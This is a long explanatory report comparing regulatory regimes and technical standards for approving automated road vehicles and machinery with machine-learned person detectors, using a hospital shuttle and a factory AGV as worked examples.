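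Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected it to take effect within about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Objections from more than a fifth of them, at least 13 of the 62, would block the regulation. Otherwise it enters into force when the six months end, in late January 2027.

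The regulation covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and two classes of light four-wheeled vehicle, so it applies to the shuttle. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, late edits changed some requirements on data recording and on what the vehicle does when it can no longer drive normally. A maker that prepared from the January 2026 draft should check the requirements on both subjects in the final text.

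### What the maker must produce

The maker first needs a safety management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to find and control risks throughout the life of the ADS. An authority audits this system. Under draft guidance on the rules, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the authority should check that the maker's safety policy covers governance, recognises the inherent risks of the work and describes how staff will take part in a safety culture. For the shuttle, an auditor might ask who can halt a software release if a tester reports that the detector missed a pedestrian.

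The second requirement is a safety case. The national approval authority reviews it under Regulation 185, according to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, 2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) confirms that approval under the adopted rules depends on this structured case.

The evidence has to include simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, because no single method is sufficient. The maker must also show that its test tools are credible. If a simulator makes wet tarmac look dry to the shuttle's cameras, a thousand simulated stops in the rain are very little evidence that the shuttle can stop in real rain. Combining the methods is difficult in practice, and Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) report that matching each test's requirements to the capabilities of each test site or simulator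 remains a challenge.

After approval, the maker must monitor the shuttle in service and report significant safety events. Each vehicle must also carry a system that records safety-relevant data. This recording duty is broader than the one in EU machinery law, which requires a log of safety decisions only for self-evolving systems.

The rules set few fixed pass marks. In March 2026, Japan's representative told the forum that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Two authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same shuttle, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient decision would count in every member country that applies the regulation. Shared guidance should reduce that risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*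 (2026) describes a spring draft of this guidance, with a restructured version due in September. Officials also plan at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### The standard of a competent and careful driver

The UN rules require an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they do not define that driver in numbers. The draft guidance favours no single method of comparison and leaves makers to explain how they made it and allowed for national differences.

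One method is to model a reference driver. Suppose a careful driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. At 20 mph, that driver needs about 17 metres to stop. If someone steps out 25 metres ahead and the shuttle hits them, it has done worse than the driver would have. If someone steps out 8 metres ahead, the driver hits them at 20 mph, before braking. A shuttle that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard still hits them, but at about 12 mph, so it would pass this comparison despite the collision.

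The result depends heavily on the assumptions. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the reference driver needs more than 21 metres to stop, so the shuttle has an easier standard to meet. Braking at that rate could also injure a passenger standing in the shuttle, a risk that does not arise in the reference driver's car. A maker could instead compare crash rates with those of human drivers, but it would need figures for similar roads and speeds, because national averages include motorways.

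This standard also differs from British workplace law, which requires an employer to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, even if the machine is already safer than a human driver. Under the UN rules, a maker might argue that its vehicle already compares well enough with a human driver, so it can leave out a cheap extra sensor. The separate requirement to avoid unreasonable risk should weaken that argument, but the authority has to decide what is unreasonable.

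### EU Regulation 2022/1426 and Eriksson's criticism

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's procedures and technical specifications for approving the automated driving system (ADS) of a fully automated vehicle. Its recitals list what it covers: the maker's safety management system, the traffic scenarios to consider, criteria for judging the maker's safety concept and test results, and the data the maker must report once vehicles are in use. The safety concept is the maker's account of how the design deals with relevant hazards, so together with the test results it comes close to a safety case.

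The current version dates from 24 March 2026. Among other changes, the European Union reworded the definition of automated valet parking, which covers parking systems whether or not they use outside equipment, such as markers and sensors in the car park. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add the new UN regulation to its approval law soon after the June vote.

In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), Magnus Eriksson of Lund University argues that regulators wrote the 2022 rules this way because they cannot fully inspect or verify an ADS in a laboratory. Eriksson starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three reasons why outsiders cannot understand an algorithm: its owner may keep it secret, the outsiders may lack the technical training, or a learned model may work in ways that people cannot follow. Eriksson extends these reasons to include behaviour that emerges only when a vehicle operates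 in an open physical environment. For example, nobody could predict from its code alone how the shuttle would respond to a cyclist who is also reacting to it.

On this analysis, the regulation uses three substitutes for inspecting the opaque component:

- Limits on operating conditions reduce the range of situations the ADS has to handle. If the maker cannot show that the shuttle detects people in fog, it can exclude fog.
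- Scenario tests judge the behaviour of the whole vehicle. The examiner sees whether the shuttle stops for a person in dark clothing, without having to know how the detector classified them.
- Road testing and surveillance after sale continue the examination once the vehicle is in use. If the shuttle has trouble with a situation that nobody tested, the maker's reports should reveal it.

Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty, and that the laboratory extends onto the road with the public as its subjects. Regulators and makers then keep adjusting the rules and the technology. The UN's plan to amend its new rules by 2029 fits this description.

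The rules reasonably focus on testing behaviour, because an examiner could not tell from the numbers inside a trained model whether it detects people at dusk. Examiners judge human drivers in much the same way, from a short sample of driving on real roads. The EU rules also require the authority to assess whether the safety concept covers the relevant hazards.

A maker also cannot remove all the uncertainty before launch. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2023), a report for the UK Department for Transport, points out that a new low-speed service cannot produce enough data for a statistical comparison with human drivers until it is running. Refusing approval until that data existed would keep every such vehicle off the road permanently, including those that would prevent injuries.

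This defence is weaker for the people who meet the first vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. The company found the fault through monitoring and acted across its fleet, but only after the cars had put people at risk. Eriksson can therefore fairly call this a public experiment, but that does not show it is unjustified. Whether it is justified depends on how cautiously the operator starts and how quickly someone can stop the service. Both are easier to control for a single shuttle route than for a fleet across a city.

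### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a self-driving vehicle in Great Britain if it can drive itself safely and legally. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the maker or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. If no one on board could take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. For the shuttle, the developer would need the authorisation and the bus company would probably need the licence.

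The Act also requires a Statement of Safety Principles, which the government uses to decide whether a vehicle is safe enough. The principles must be designed to make vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to improve road safety overall. The second aim is more demanding, because a vehicle that only matched a careful driver might add traffic without preventing any crashes.

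The government consulted on a draft of the statement in 2026. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by ITS UK, a trade association for transport technology companies, summarises the principles, which include obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather, staying within defined limits and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. The shuttle's developer would need these details too, because a principle that the shuttle should anticipate hazards does not specify how soon it must detect a child between parked cars, or how many tests would prove that it does.

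Gardner, writing in July 2026, expected British secondary legislation and guidance on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring, and advised developers to prepare robust safety cases. Britain also backed the UN rules, and Gardner expects British technical requirements to follow them. Developers should therefore plan to submit a safety case, although much of the detail has yet to appear and the exact contents of a British application are still uncertain.

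### The United States and California

No federal safety rule in the United States yet specifically covers automated driving. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which assume a human driver, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can pursue defects afterwards. In its March 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) describes plans to adapt the rules on lighting, windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear selection for vehicles without manual controls. Meanwhile, it grants exemptions, including the first for an American-built automated vehicle, made by Zoox. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports a further proposal in October for equipment on vehicles that only an automated driving system can drive.

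These changes cover equipment, not how well the vehicle drives. NHTSA plans a separate rule that would list driving abilities and set an objective test for each. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg, in a report republished by Claims Journal, that a maker should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Officials want to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends. The plan differs sharply from the UN approach. Fixed tests would give the shuttle's maker more certainty and make it harder to disguise a poor vehicle with a persuasive document. However, a maker could tune the shuttle to pass known tests, and the tests might omit the hazard that matters on its route.

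The United States voted for the global technical regulation, but its vote does not require American manufacturers to write safety cases. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can give written notice that it will not.

Congress has considered the SELF DRIVE bill, which would require makers to prepare a safety case for any ADS and submit it to NHTSA, though they could certify it themselves, according to Smart Cities Dive. A House subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). A separate transport bill, which would create a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles, passed its House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May (Holland & Knight, 2026).

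California already requires a safety case, a requirement that Congress is debating. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a maker must get permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for testing with a safety driver, then for driverless testing, then for deployment. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), applications must include a comprehensive description of the safety case, which the DMV reviews, possibly with outside experts.

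California also sets minimum test distances. Most light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each test stage, but low-speed vehicles need only 10,000. One shuttle averaging 10 mph for eight hours a day would take 125 days to cover that distance. Completing it is weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle that injured someone once every 10,000 miles on average would still have about a 37 per cent chance of finishing a stage without injuring anyone. Testing can expose frequent faults, but the safety case has to address those that may be too rare to appear during a test stage.

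Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that, after approval, any of seven specified changes requires a permit modification, with more test miles and safety case documents. One of these is a change in the days of operation, so a weekday hospital shuttle would need a permit modification before running on Sundays. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* adds that the department can limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it operates. These powers let the DMV respond to a problem without shutting down the whole service.

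### China's mandatory standard

China has approved its first mandatory national safety standard for vehicles that drive themselves under specified conditions, with or without a driver ready to take over. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the standard takes effect on 1 July 2027. An automated driving system (ADS) must be as safe as a "qualified and attentive" human driver and avoid unnecessary risks to passengers and other road users. If a driver fails to respond to a request to take over, the vehicle must manoeuvre into the safest state it can reach.

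It is less clear whether the standard requires a safety case, since China Daily describes performance requirements and does not mention one. China's representative told UN officials in January 2026 that the national rule builds on the UN draft, which requires a safety case, and adds more detailed provisions. A maker planning to sell the shuttle in China should expect to provide a safety argument and pass more specific tests, and should check the standard itself before assuming a UN safety case will be enough.

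### Approving a shuttle or a delivery robot

Some slow vehicles fall outside EU vehicle approval law altogether, rather than needing a lighter version of the same approval. The law defines a motor vehicle as having at least four wheels and a maximum design speed above 25 km/h. The 20 mph (32 km/h) shuttle meets that definition. If its maker limited it to 15 mph (24 km/h), it would not, and machinery law would probably apply instead. Machinery law would probably also apply to a delivery robot that travels along pavements at walking pace. If so, the robot's maker would have to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for detecting people, but might never have to submit a safety case to a vehicle authority. National law would still determine whether the robot could use the pavement.

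This arrangement makes some sense because a light robot at walking pace does much less damage than a minibus. But people on a pavement have no more training than people on a road, and a blind pedestrian may not know the robot is there. The maker should therefore prepare a safety argument even where no authority asks for one.

HORIBA MIRA, a British vehicle engineering company, worked with the University of York, the transport research company TRL and the self-driving software company Five to propose a scheme for low-speed vehicles. They rejected a fixed list of requirements because the technology was changing quickly and no standard method existed for showing it was safe. Instead, the maker would submit a system safety case report on the vehicle, and the operator would submit a deployment safety case report on its use on an actual route. The regulator would read these reports without having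 to examine the much larger safety cases behind them.

The proposal requires the conditions a vehicle is designed for to cover everything at the site where it will run. If e-scooters might appear on a university campus, the maker cannot exclude them from the analysis just because the vehicle handles them badly, but it can make the vehicle slow down or stop sooner near them. Approval would also depend on testing on the actual route. Tests in Greenwich and Coventry would not justify a service in Milton Keynes, because a different junction or an obstructed view could change how the vehicle behaves.

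HORIBA MIRA's scheme examines the learned component more closely than tests of overall behaviour do. The maker would set measurable targets for the shuttle's person detector, such as how many people it must find, and auditors would check whether the training and test data were relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, covers similar work. The maker would need less evidence for the detector if a separate sensor that doesn't use machine learning could also stop the shuttle. Models that learn by trial and error could enter service once frozen, but the scheme would prohibit further learning in use unless that learning could not affect safety or stayed within ranges the maker had already validated.

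The scheme sets no minimum mileage, unlike California's. The maker has to argue that its mixture of road, track and simulated tests is sufficient. Testers would also record the vehicle's harmless mistakes, such as not detecting a pedestrian who stayed off the road. This finds faults sooner than counting collisions, because the same mistake could injure the next pedestrian. The disadvantage of relying on the maker's argument is that the regulator needs staff who can judge whether it is sound, which takes more expertise than checking a mileage total.

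The Department for Transport does not appear to have published a decision on the proposal or created a separate approval route for low-speed vehicles. The 2024 Act does divide responsibility between a developer and an operator, but the Law Commissions, which advise the government on law reform, had already recommended that division in 2022. The UN rules now require a safety case from the maker, but they have no obvious equivalent to the operator's report on a particular route. That report may be the most useful part of the proposal for a simple shuttle. An operator could still write one voluntarily, and British licensing rules may yet require something similar.

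| Regime | Document required | Who judges it | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 (expected in force January 2027) | Safety case, safety management system and test evidence | National approval authority | Maker monitors vehicles and reports safety events |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety management system, safety concept and test results | National approval authority | Maker reports data from use |
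| Great Britain, 2024 Act | Details awaited; developers should expect to submit a safety case | Secretary of State for Transport | Monitoring and enforcement, with details awaited |
| United States, federal | Maker's own certification to vehicle standards; no safety case | Maker, with no approval before sale | NHTSA investigates defects; makers recall vehicles |
| California | Description of the safety case, plus test mileage | State DMV, possibly with outside experts | Data reporting, permit changes and operating restrictions |
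| China (from July 2027) | Evidence of meeting the national standard; safety case unconfirmed | National regulators | Probably similar to the UN rules on which the standard builds |
| HORIBA MIRA's proposal for low-speed vehicles | Maker's and operator's safety case reports | Regulator | Monitoring to check the assumptions in both reports |

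## Checking which standards cover a learned component

Neither machinery law nor the vehicle rules specify how many people a detector may miss. Makers look for this detail in technical standards, most of which come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). HSE advises makers to check that a standard's scope, and the legal requirements it covers, match what their own risk assessment found. The AGV's maker can do this by taking one hazard, such as driving into a worker in dark overalls, and checking how far each standard's requirements cover it.

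### The three layers of machinery standards

ISO's *Safety of machinery — General principles for design* (2010), usually known as ISO 12100, sets out a method for finding hazards and reducing risk in any machine, and committees build more specific standards on it. The designer first removes or limits the hazard itself, for example by giving the AGV a motor too weak to exceed walking pace. The designer then adds protective devices, such as a scanner that stops the AGV, and uses warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. A maker who could slow the AGV without spoiling its usefulness should therefore do so before relying on any detector.

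For the worker in dark overalls, this method leads the maker to fit a detector, but it doesn't cover how well a trained model has to detect. A companion document, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO/TR 22100-5), deals with machine learning in machines that follow ISO 12100, but it excludes safety-related sensors, where the AGV's maker most needs help. ISO is now revising ISO 12100. According to a blog post by Cristal Standards (2025), the disagreements include whether the standard should use the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" at all.

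The middle layer covers the reliability of control systems. IEC 61508 is the parent standard for all industries, while IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1 apply the same ideas to machinery. The AGV's maker would normally choose one of the two machinery standards, set a SIL or performance level for the stopping function, and design the hardware and software to that level. These standards work well when an engineer can specify exactly what the sensor should respond to, but they are of little help in deciding whether a camera can tell a crouching person from a sack.

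The most specific layer of standards covers one kind of machine. Sirris, a Belgian industrial research centre, lists ISO 3691-4:2023 as the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, which include the AGV. Its requirements take precedence where they differ from those of a general standard. ISO 3691-4 requires performance level d for the system that detects people. Testers check detection with a cylinder 200 mm across and 600 mm long, laid on the floor to represent a fallen person, and another 70 mm across and 400 mm tall, stood upright to represent a lower leg.

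Cylinders are a sensible test for a laser scanner, which only has to register that something is there, but a poor one for a camera model that has learned to find people. A good model might correctly classify the cylinder as an object rather than a person, and the machine would drive on and fail the test. A maker could pass by adding pictures of cylinders to the training data, without making the model any better at finding a kneeling worker.

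ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms and the cells in which integrators install them. The AGV has no arm, so the standard matters only if somebody mounts one on its flatbed or the AGV delivers parts into a robot's working area.

### Why software rules do not fit a person detector

The middle layer causes the most trouble for a learned component. An engineer who follows these standards rates the risk of a failure, looks up the required SIL in one table, and then finds the development measures for that SIL in others. For software, the measures include coding rules, design reviews and coverage testing, in which testers run every branch of the program at least once. All of these measures guard against mistakes by the people who specify and write the code.

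Coverage testing shows how badly these measures fit a learned component. A written rule that cuts the drive when an object is within two metres has two branches, and two tests exercise both. A typical neural network performs the same sequence of calculations on every image, so one photograph of an empty floor can exercise practically all of its code. The maker could report full coverage without testing the detector on an image of a person. Coverage testing would not reveal the AGV's trouble with dark clothing, which comes from its training data.

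Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, examined this problem for ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI. The two Fraunhofer engineers, who also wrote the article for KAN, considered the obvious repair, which is to add tables of measures for AI at each SIL. They found two obstacles:

- The standards contain no measure of how effective the existing software rules are. Nobody can therefore show that a new measure for AI, such as collecting more varied images, is as good as the traditional measures at the same SIL.
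- Trained models make too many errors. Adler and Klaes put the usual rate for common classification tasks at between one in 10 and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many of the accepted improvements. The target for SIL 4 is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000.

SIL 4 is too strict a comparison for the AGV. Machinery standards stop at SIL 3, and the AGV's stopping function probably needs performance level d, which corresponds to SIL 2. The SIL 2 target is between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000, which a good model could reach. However, the per-demand scale applies to safety functions that have to act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency valve in a chemical plant. An AGV that shares its floor with people needs its detector all day, so engineers grade the detector by dangerous failures per hour.

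Suppose people step into the AGV's path ten times an hour and the detector misses one in 1,000, the best rate in the range. It then misses someone about once every 100 hours, or 10,000 times in a million hours, while performance level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure in that time.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats an error on one image as a missed person. A camera takes many images a second, so the detector has several chances to see someone before the cart arrives. If the errors were independent, three chances would reduce an error rate of one in 1,000 to one in a billion. But errors with a common cause are not independent, and a detector that misses dark overalls in one image will probably miss them in the next. The error rates also date from 2022, and a current model trained for a single factory may do better, but it would have to do thousands of times better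 to close the gap through accuracy alone.

The standards do not require the maker to do this calculation, because their numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults. A camera whose electronics fail dangerously once in two million hours could meet the hourly figure for performance level d even if its model misses one person in ten. The maker would still have to follow the software rules, but doing so would not reveal the missed detections. A certificate that gives a performance level for a camera system is useful only if it also covers what the model can detect, and the AGV's maker should ask the supplier whether it does before buying the system.

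### The ExamAI argument for assurance cases

Adler and Klaes propose replacing the tables with an assurance case, the broader term for a safety case. The maker would argue that the measures chosen for a particular product are sufficient, instead of relying on a general rule that links a SIL to a list of measures. In their outline, the maker starts by showing that ordinary safety software could not reasonably do the trained model's job, and then shows that the design reduces the consequences of the model's errors, for example through plausibility checks.

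If a trained model is still necessary, the maker has to support two claims about it. The first is that the maker has reduced the probability of each critical failure as far as reasonably practicable, which depends on how the team specified, built and analysed the model and how it will supervise the model in use. The second is that the remaining probability meets a stated target, which depends mainly on testing. The maker needs both because a diligent team can still produce a detector that misses too many people, and a team whose detector meets the target might have ignored a practicable improvement.

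For the AGV, this argument might be very short. If a laser scanner can stop the cart in time, the maker has no good reason to use a trained model for the same function. The proposal matters more where people may be out of the scanner's view, for example when someone leans into the cart's path over a workbench that hides their legs.

Adler and Klaes make another criticism of existing standards, though it matters less for a simple cart. They argue that traditional protective devices, such as an emergency stop, reduce performance because they react the same way in every situation, whereas an autonomous machine could steer round a person. To do that safely, the machine must predict where the person will go, and the designer must find every assumption behind the prediction. In an open yard, where cyclists might appear, the list of assumptions may never be complete. The AGV's maker can avoid most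 of this problem by having the cart stop and accepting the lost time.

Experts from industry, accident insurers and standards committees raised several difficulties with the proposal at a workshop. Two auditors might reach different conclusions about the same safety case, and researchers have no justified way to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Suppliers may not want to disclose how their components work. Few people understand both safety engineering and data science. A checklist also takes less thought than a safety case, so it can be faster and cheaper.

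The cost is a real objection for a small company that makes one type of cart. The possibility that auditors will disagree is a weaker reason to keep the existing tables, because they can agree about a coverage report that has little bearing on whether the cart detects people. The workshop shows that assurance cases need shared guidance on their content. Adler and Klaes wanted public support for writing it, along with experimental sites where makers and authorities could try the method on real machines. They found in 2022 that mining, agriculture and manufacturing had almost completely neglected assurance cases in practice. The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 did cover machinery and made assurance cases a central requirement, but it was unclear whether industry would accept it.

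### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its usage levels

The first international document on the subject followed in January 2024. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions.

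The report includes an example scheme that classifies AI by its role and by how well existing methods can handle it. The role determines the usage level. The AGV examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the report.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the AGV |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | Camera detector that stops the cart |
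| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but cannot make its decisions | Model that warns maintenance staff of a dirty lens |
| B1 | Used only in development, where it can make decisions about the safety function | Tool that writes part of the stopping program |
| B2 | Used only in development, without making such decisions | Tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | AI steering on a cart with a separate safety scanner |
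| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | Software that forecasts demand for parts |

Steering software can belong in level C, although many makers will assume that it belongs in level D. A steering model that cuts corners might send the cart towards people 50 times a shift instead of five, which gives the same scanner ten times as many chances to fail. The maker therefore needs some evidence about how the AI steers, but much less than if the AI had to stop the cart.

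The scheme also has three technology classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology using existing functional safety standards, which might be possible for a small decision tree that they can read from top to bottom. Those standards are insufficient for Class II, but additional methods can reduce the risk enough. Nobody has identified a suitable set of methods for Class III. The scheme offers no way to justify using Class III technology in a safety function, although the technology could still run in level D.

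A camera detector that stops the AGV is at level A1 and probably in Class II. Its class is uncertain because of a weakness in the scheme. The boundary between Classes II and III depends on whether the available methods reduce the risk enough, which is what the maker set out to establish. For Class II technology, the maker selects the properties the system needs in its application, such as robustness to changes in lighting, and sets acceptance criteria for them. The report gives methods for meeting these criteria but does not set pass marks.

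TR 5469 is more helpful on what can go wrong. Adding data may not fill gaps in the training set, because common situations can outweigh rare but critical ones. If the AGV's maker adds 100,000 new images from ordinary shifts and only ten of people lying on the floor, the detector may improve on average while becoming no better, or even worse, at finding someone who has collapsed. TR 5469 also warns that a model that keeps learning in use moves away from the behaviour its developers tested.

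In 2022 Adler and Klaes thought the draft of TR 5469 was moving towards fixed rules rather than assurance cases. The published version falls between the two. Its scheme resembles a SIL table, but for Class II technology the maker has to choose and defend the methods, and a safety case is a natural place for that.

### The requirements still in draft

ISO and IEC are turning this information into requirements in a technical specification, TS 22440. They registered its first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. According to BSI, the British standards body, a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. In *Artificial intelligence*, a scope notice for the first part, the German standards body DIN says that makers should use that part together with the applicable functional safety standards. The AGV's maker would therefore still need ISO 13849-1 or IEC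 62061.

The third part, which gives examples of how to apply the requirements, was a committee draft in spring 2026. The project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* shows that the comment period closed in April and lists no later stage. A committee draft can still change substantially, so a maker can take ideas from it but cannot sensibly claim to comply with it.

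In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a 2025 post to an engineers' mailing list, Kindermann wrote that the group wanted to bring functional safety management to AI developers. Kindermann, who took part in the work and is head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, had seen people put data into a system and cheer if it behaved nicely. He wanted them to manage requirements and versions and to provide solid proof that the concept works. He also wrote that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain after an accident why they took the risk, but he expected that engineers might one day have to explain why they had not used it.

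This approach keeps more of the traditional system than Adler and Klaes recommended, and it will help with some of the AGV's problems. A maker that manages versions properly can prove which training data produced the model in each cart, so it can tell which carts to recall if the data turns out to contain no pictures of people in dark clothing. But good management will not by itself establish how many people in dark clothing the detector must find.

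### Standards for safety-related sensors

Standards for sensors come closest to answering that question. The established series, IEC 61496, covers devices such as light curtains and laser scanners. Its guidance is clear but limited to particular technologies, typical indoor factory conditions and the detection of adults by shape and reflectivity. Cameras that classify objects and systems that combine radar with cameras fall outside these limits.

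IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), technical specification TS 62998-1, applies to any sensor that protects people, indoors or outdoors. IEC plans to replace it with a full standard, which is in draft as *Safety of machinery* (2026). The draft lists AGVs among the machines that have created demand for new kinds of sensor, and says the general control-system standards give too little guidance to prevent a sensor from missing people in certain surroundings. National committees finished voting on the draft in May 2026, and a standards catalogue lists the European version for publication in September 2027. Until then the draft can change, and IEC warns readers not to use it for reference.

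The maker first describes the physical properties of the people or objects the sensor has to detect, defines the zone in which it must detect them, and lists environmental influences that could interfere, such as dust or sunlight. The maker then assigns a performance class that corresponds to a SIL or performance level, tests the sensor against all of these requirements, and tells the customer the limits of use. The draft also covers combinations of sensors and caps the performance class a maker can claim by combining two. It provides no way for makers to rely on a good record in service.

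The draft has two sets of figures that come closer than anything else in machinery standards to defining an acceptable error rate. For sensors in frequent use, one set limits how often environmental interference may cause a loss of detection, and the other gives the minimum probability that the sensor's decision is correct. A maker could compare a learned detector's test results with these figures, but not with the software tables of IEC 61508.

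The figures apply only within the limits of use specified by the manufacturer, because the draft defines a loss of detection as a failure to detect within those limits. If the AGV's maker excludes people in dark clothing, failing to detect a worker in navy overalls doesn't count as a loss of detection. The exclusion may be honest and even useful, because the employer then knows that everyone on the floor needs a bright vest. Adler and Klaes give a similar example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their warmth and so restricts what they may wear. But safety then depends on the employer's ability to enforce a dress code, which a visiting lorry driver may not know about. The safety case therefore has to show that the limits of use are realistic for the building.

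Another part of the series, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), or TS 62998-3, deals directly with trained models. It provides separate development paths for algorithms that engineers write from requirements and those they create from training data. IEC wrote it after the first assessments under TS 62998-1 showed that sensor makers needed more guidance on sensor technology and algorithms. It covers integration and maintenance as well as design, so it applies to an integrator that adds its own trained model to a purchased camera.

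This specification is also relevant to detecting the worker in dark overalls. An annex lists the reflectance of skin and clothing, so a maker can choose test materials that represent the darkest clothing a sensor is likely to encounter. The maker derives the relevant properties from the intended use as far as is reasonably practical. Otherwise, the integrator or user identifies them on site, following a procedure the maker supplies. The AGV's sales contract should therefore make clear who has to find out what the night shift wears.

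A laser scanner detects a person if enough light comes back, so its performance depends largely on reflectivity. A learned camera detector is harder to test by reflectivity. It may find a person in black clothing standing against a pale wall but miss the same person bending down in front of a black machine, although the fabric reflects the same amount of light in both cases. The maker needs tests that combine clothing, posture and background, because reflectivity values cover only clothing.

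IEC 62046, *Application of protective equipment to detect the presence of persons* (July 2026), covers the use of such equipment on machinery. Even a detector that works perfectly won't protect people if the integrator mounts it too high or allows too short a stopping distance.

### What the road vehicle standards add

The car industry has had separate standards for faults and poor performance for several years. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. The AGV's trouble with reflective floors is a problem of the second type, for which the machinery standards have no equally clear name.

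ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI, connecting the development of a trained model to the rest of the vehicle's safety work under ISO 26262 and covering the evidence needed for a safety argument. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO is now planning a full series to follow ISO/PAS 8800. The first part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, was a preliminary item in March 2026, and ISO has since registered it as a project. The series will apply to AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. That should include a mass-produced hospital shuttle, but it excludes the AGV. It may also exclude a one-off shuttle that an engineering firm converts from a minibus.

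UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, starts from the safety case. It adds safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case remains true once the product is in use. For the AGV, an indicator might be how many times a week the scanner stops the cart for a person the camera did not report. A rising number would be a sign of drift, perhaps before anyone gets hurt. Adler and Klaes saw no reason why makers of industrial machinery could not use the same method.

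The AGV's maker can use any of these ideas, but following a document written for road vehicles will not give a cart the presumption of conformity with machinery law. The maker also has to explain why each method suits a factory, because some road-vehicle assumptions do not hold there. For example, a car maker can usually assume that people near the vehicle are upright and visible from the waist up, but factory workers kneel, lie under machines and are hidden behind stacks of pallets.

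### British work on standards for detecting people

Britain's HSE also commissioned a study, *Review of key machinery safety standards and guidance* (RR1214, listed among HSE's 2024 reports), to identify where existing documents fall short for autonomous mobile robots, autonomous farm vehicles and AI used for machinery safety. The AGV plans its own way across the floor, so many engineers would call it an autonomous mobile robot. Farm vehicles are a harder case of the same problem, because nobody can control the light in a field or mark walkways across it. The opinions in the review are the researchers' own and not necessarily HSE policy.

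In its 2026 statement on AI, HSE says the review was meant to find ways to support the safe adoption of robotics and AI. HSE has continued this work since, and its *Annual science review* (2026) includes a case study on strengthening AI standards for people detection systems, which suggests that HSE's scientists considered the existing standards insufficient.

The construction industry has started to write its own rules. Many diggers now carry cameras that recognise a human form and sound an alarm. According to The Construction Index's *New guidance on hazard detection tech* (2025), an industry safety group has published more than 50 pages of good practice on fitting, using and managing these systems. The contractor Balfour Beatty has also issued its own technical requirements, the *HFR camera system specification*, which sets default detection zones that take effect on 1 March 2027 and includes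 test documents.

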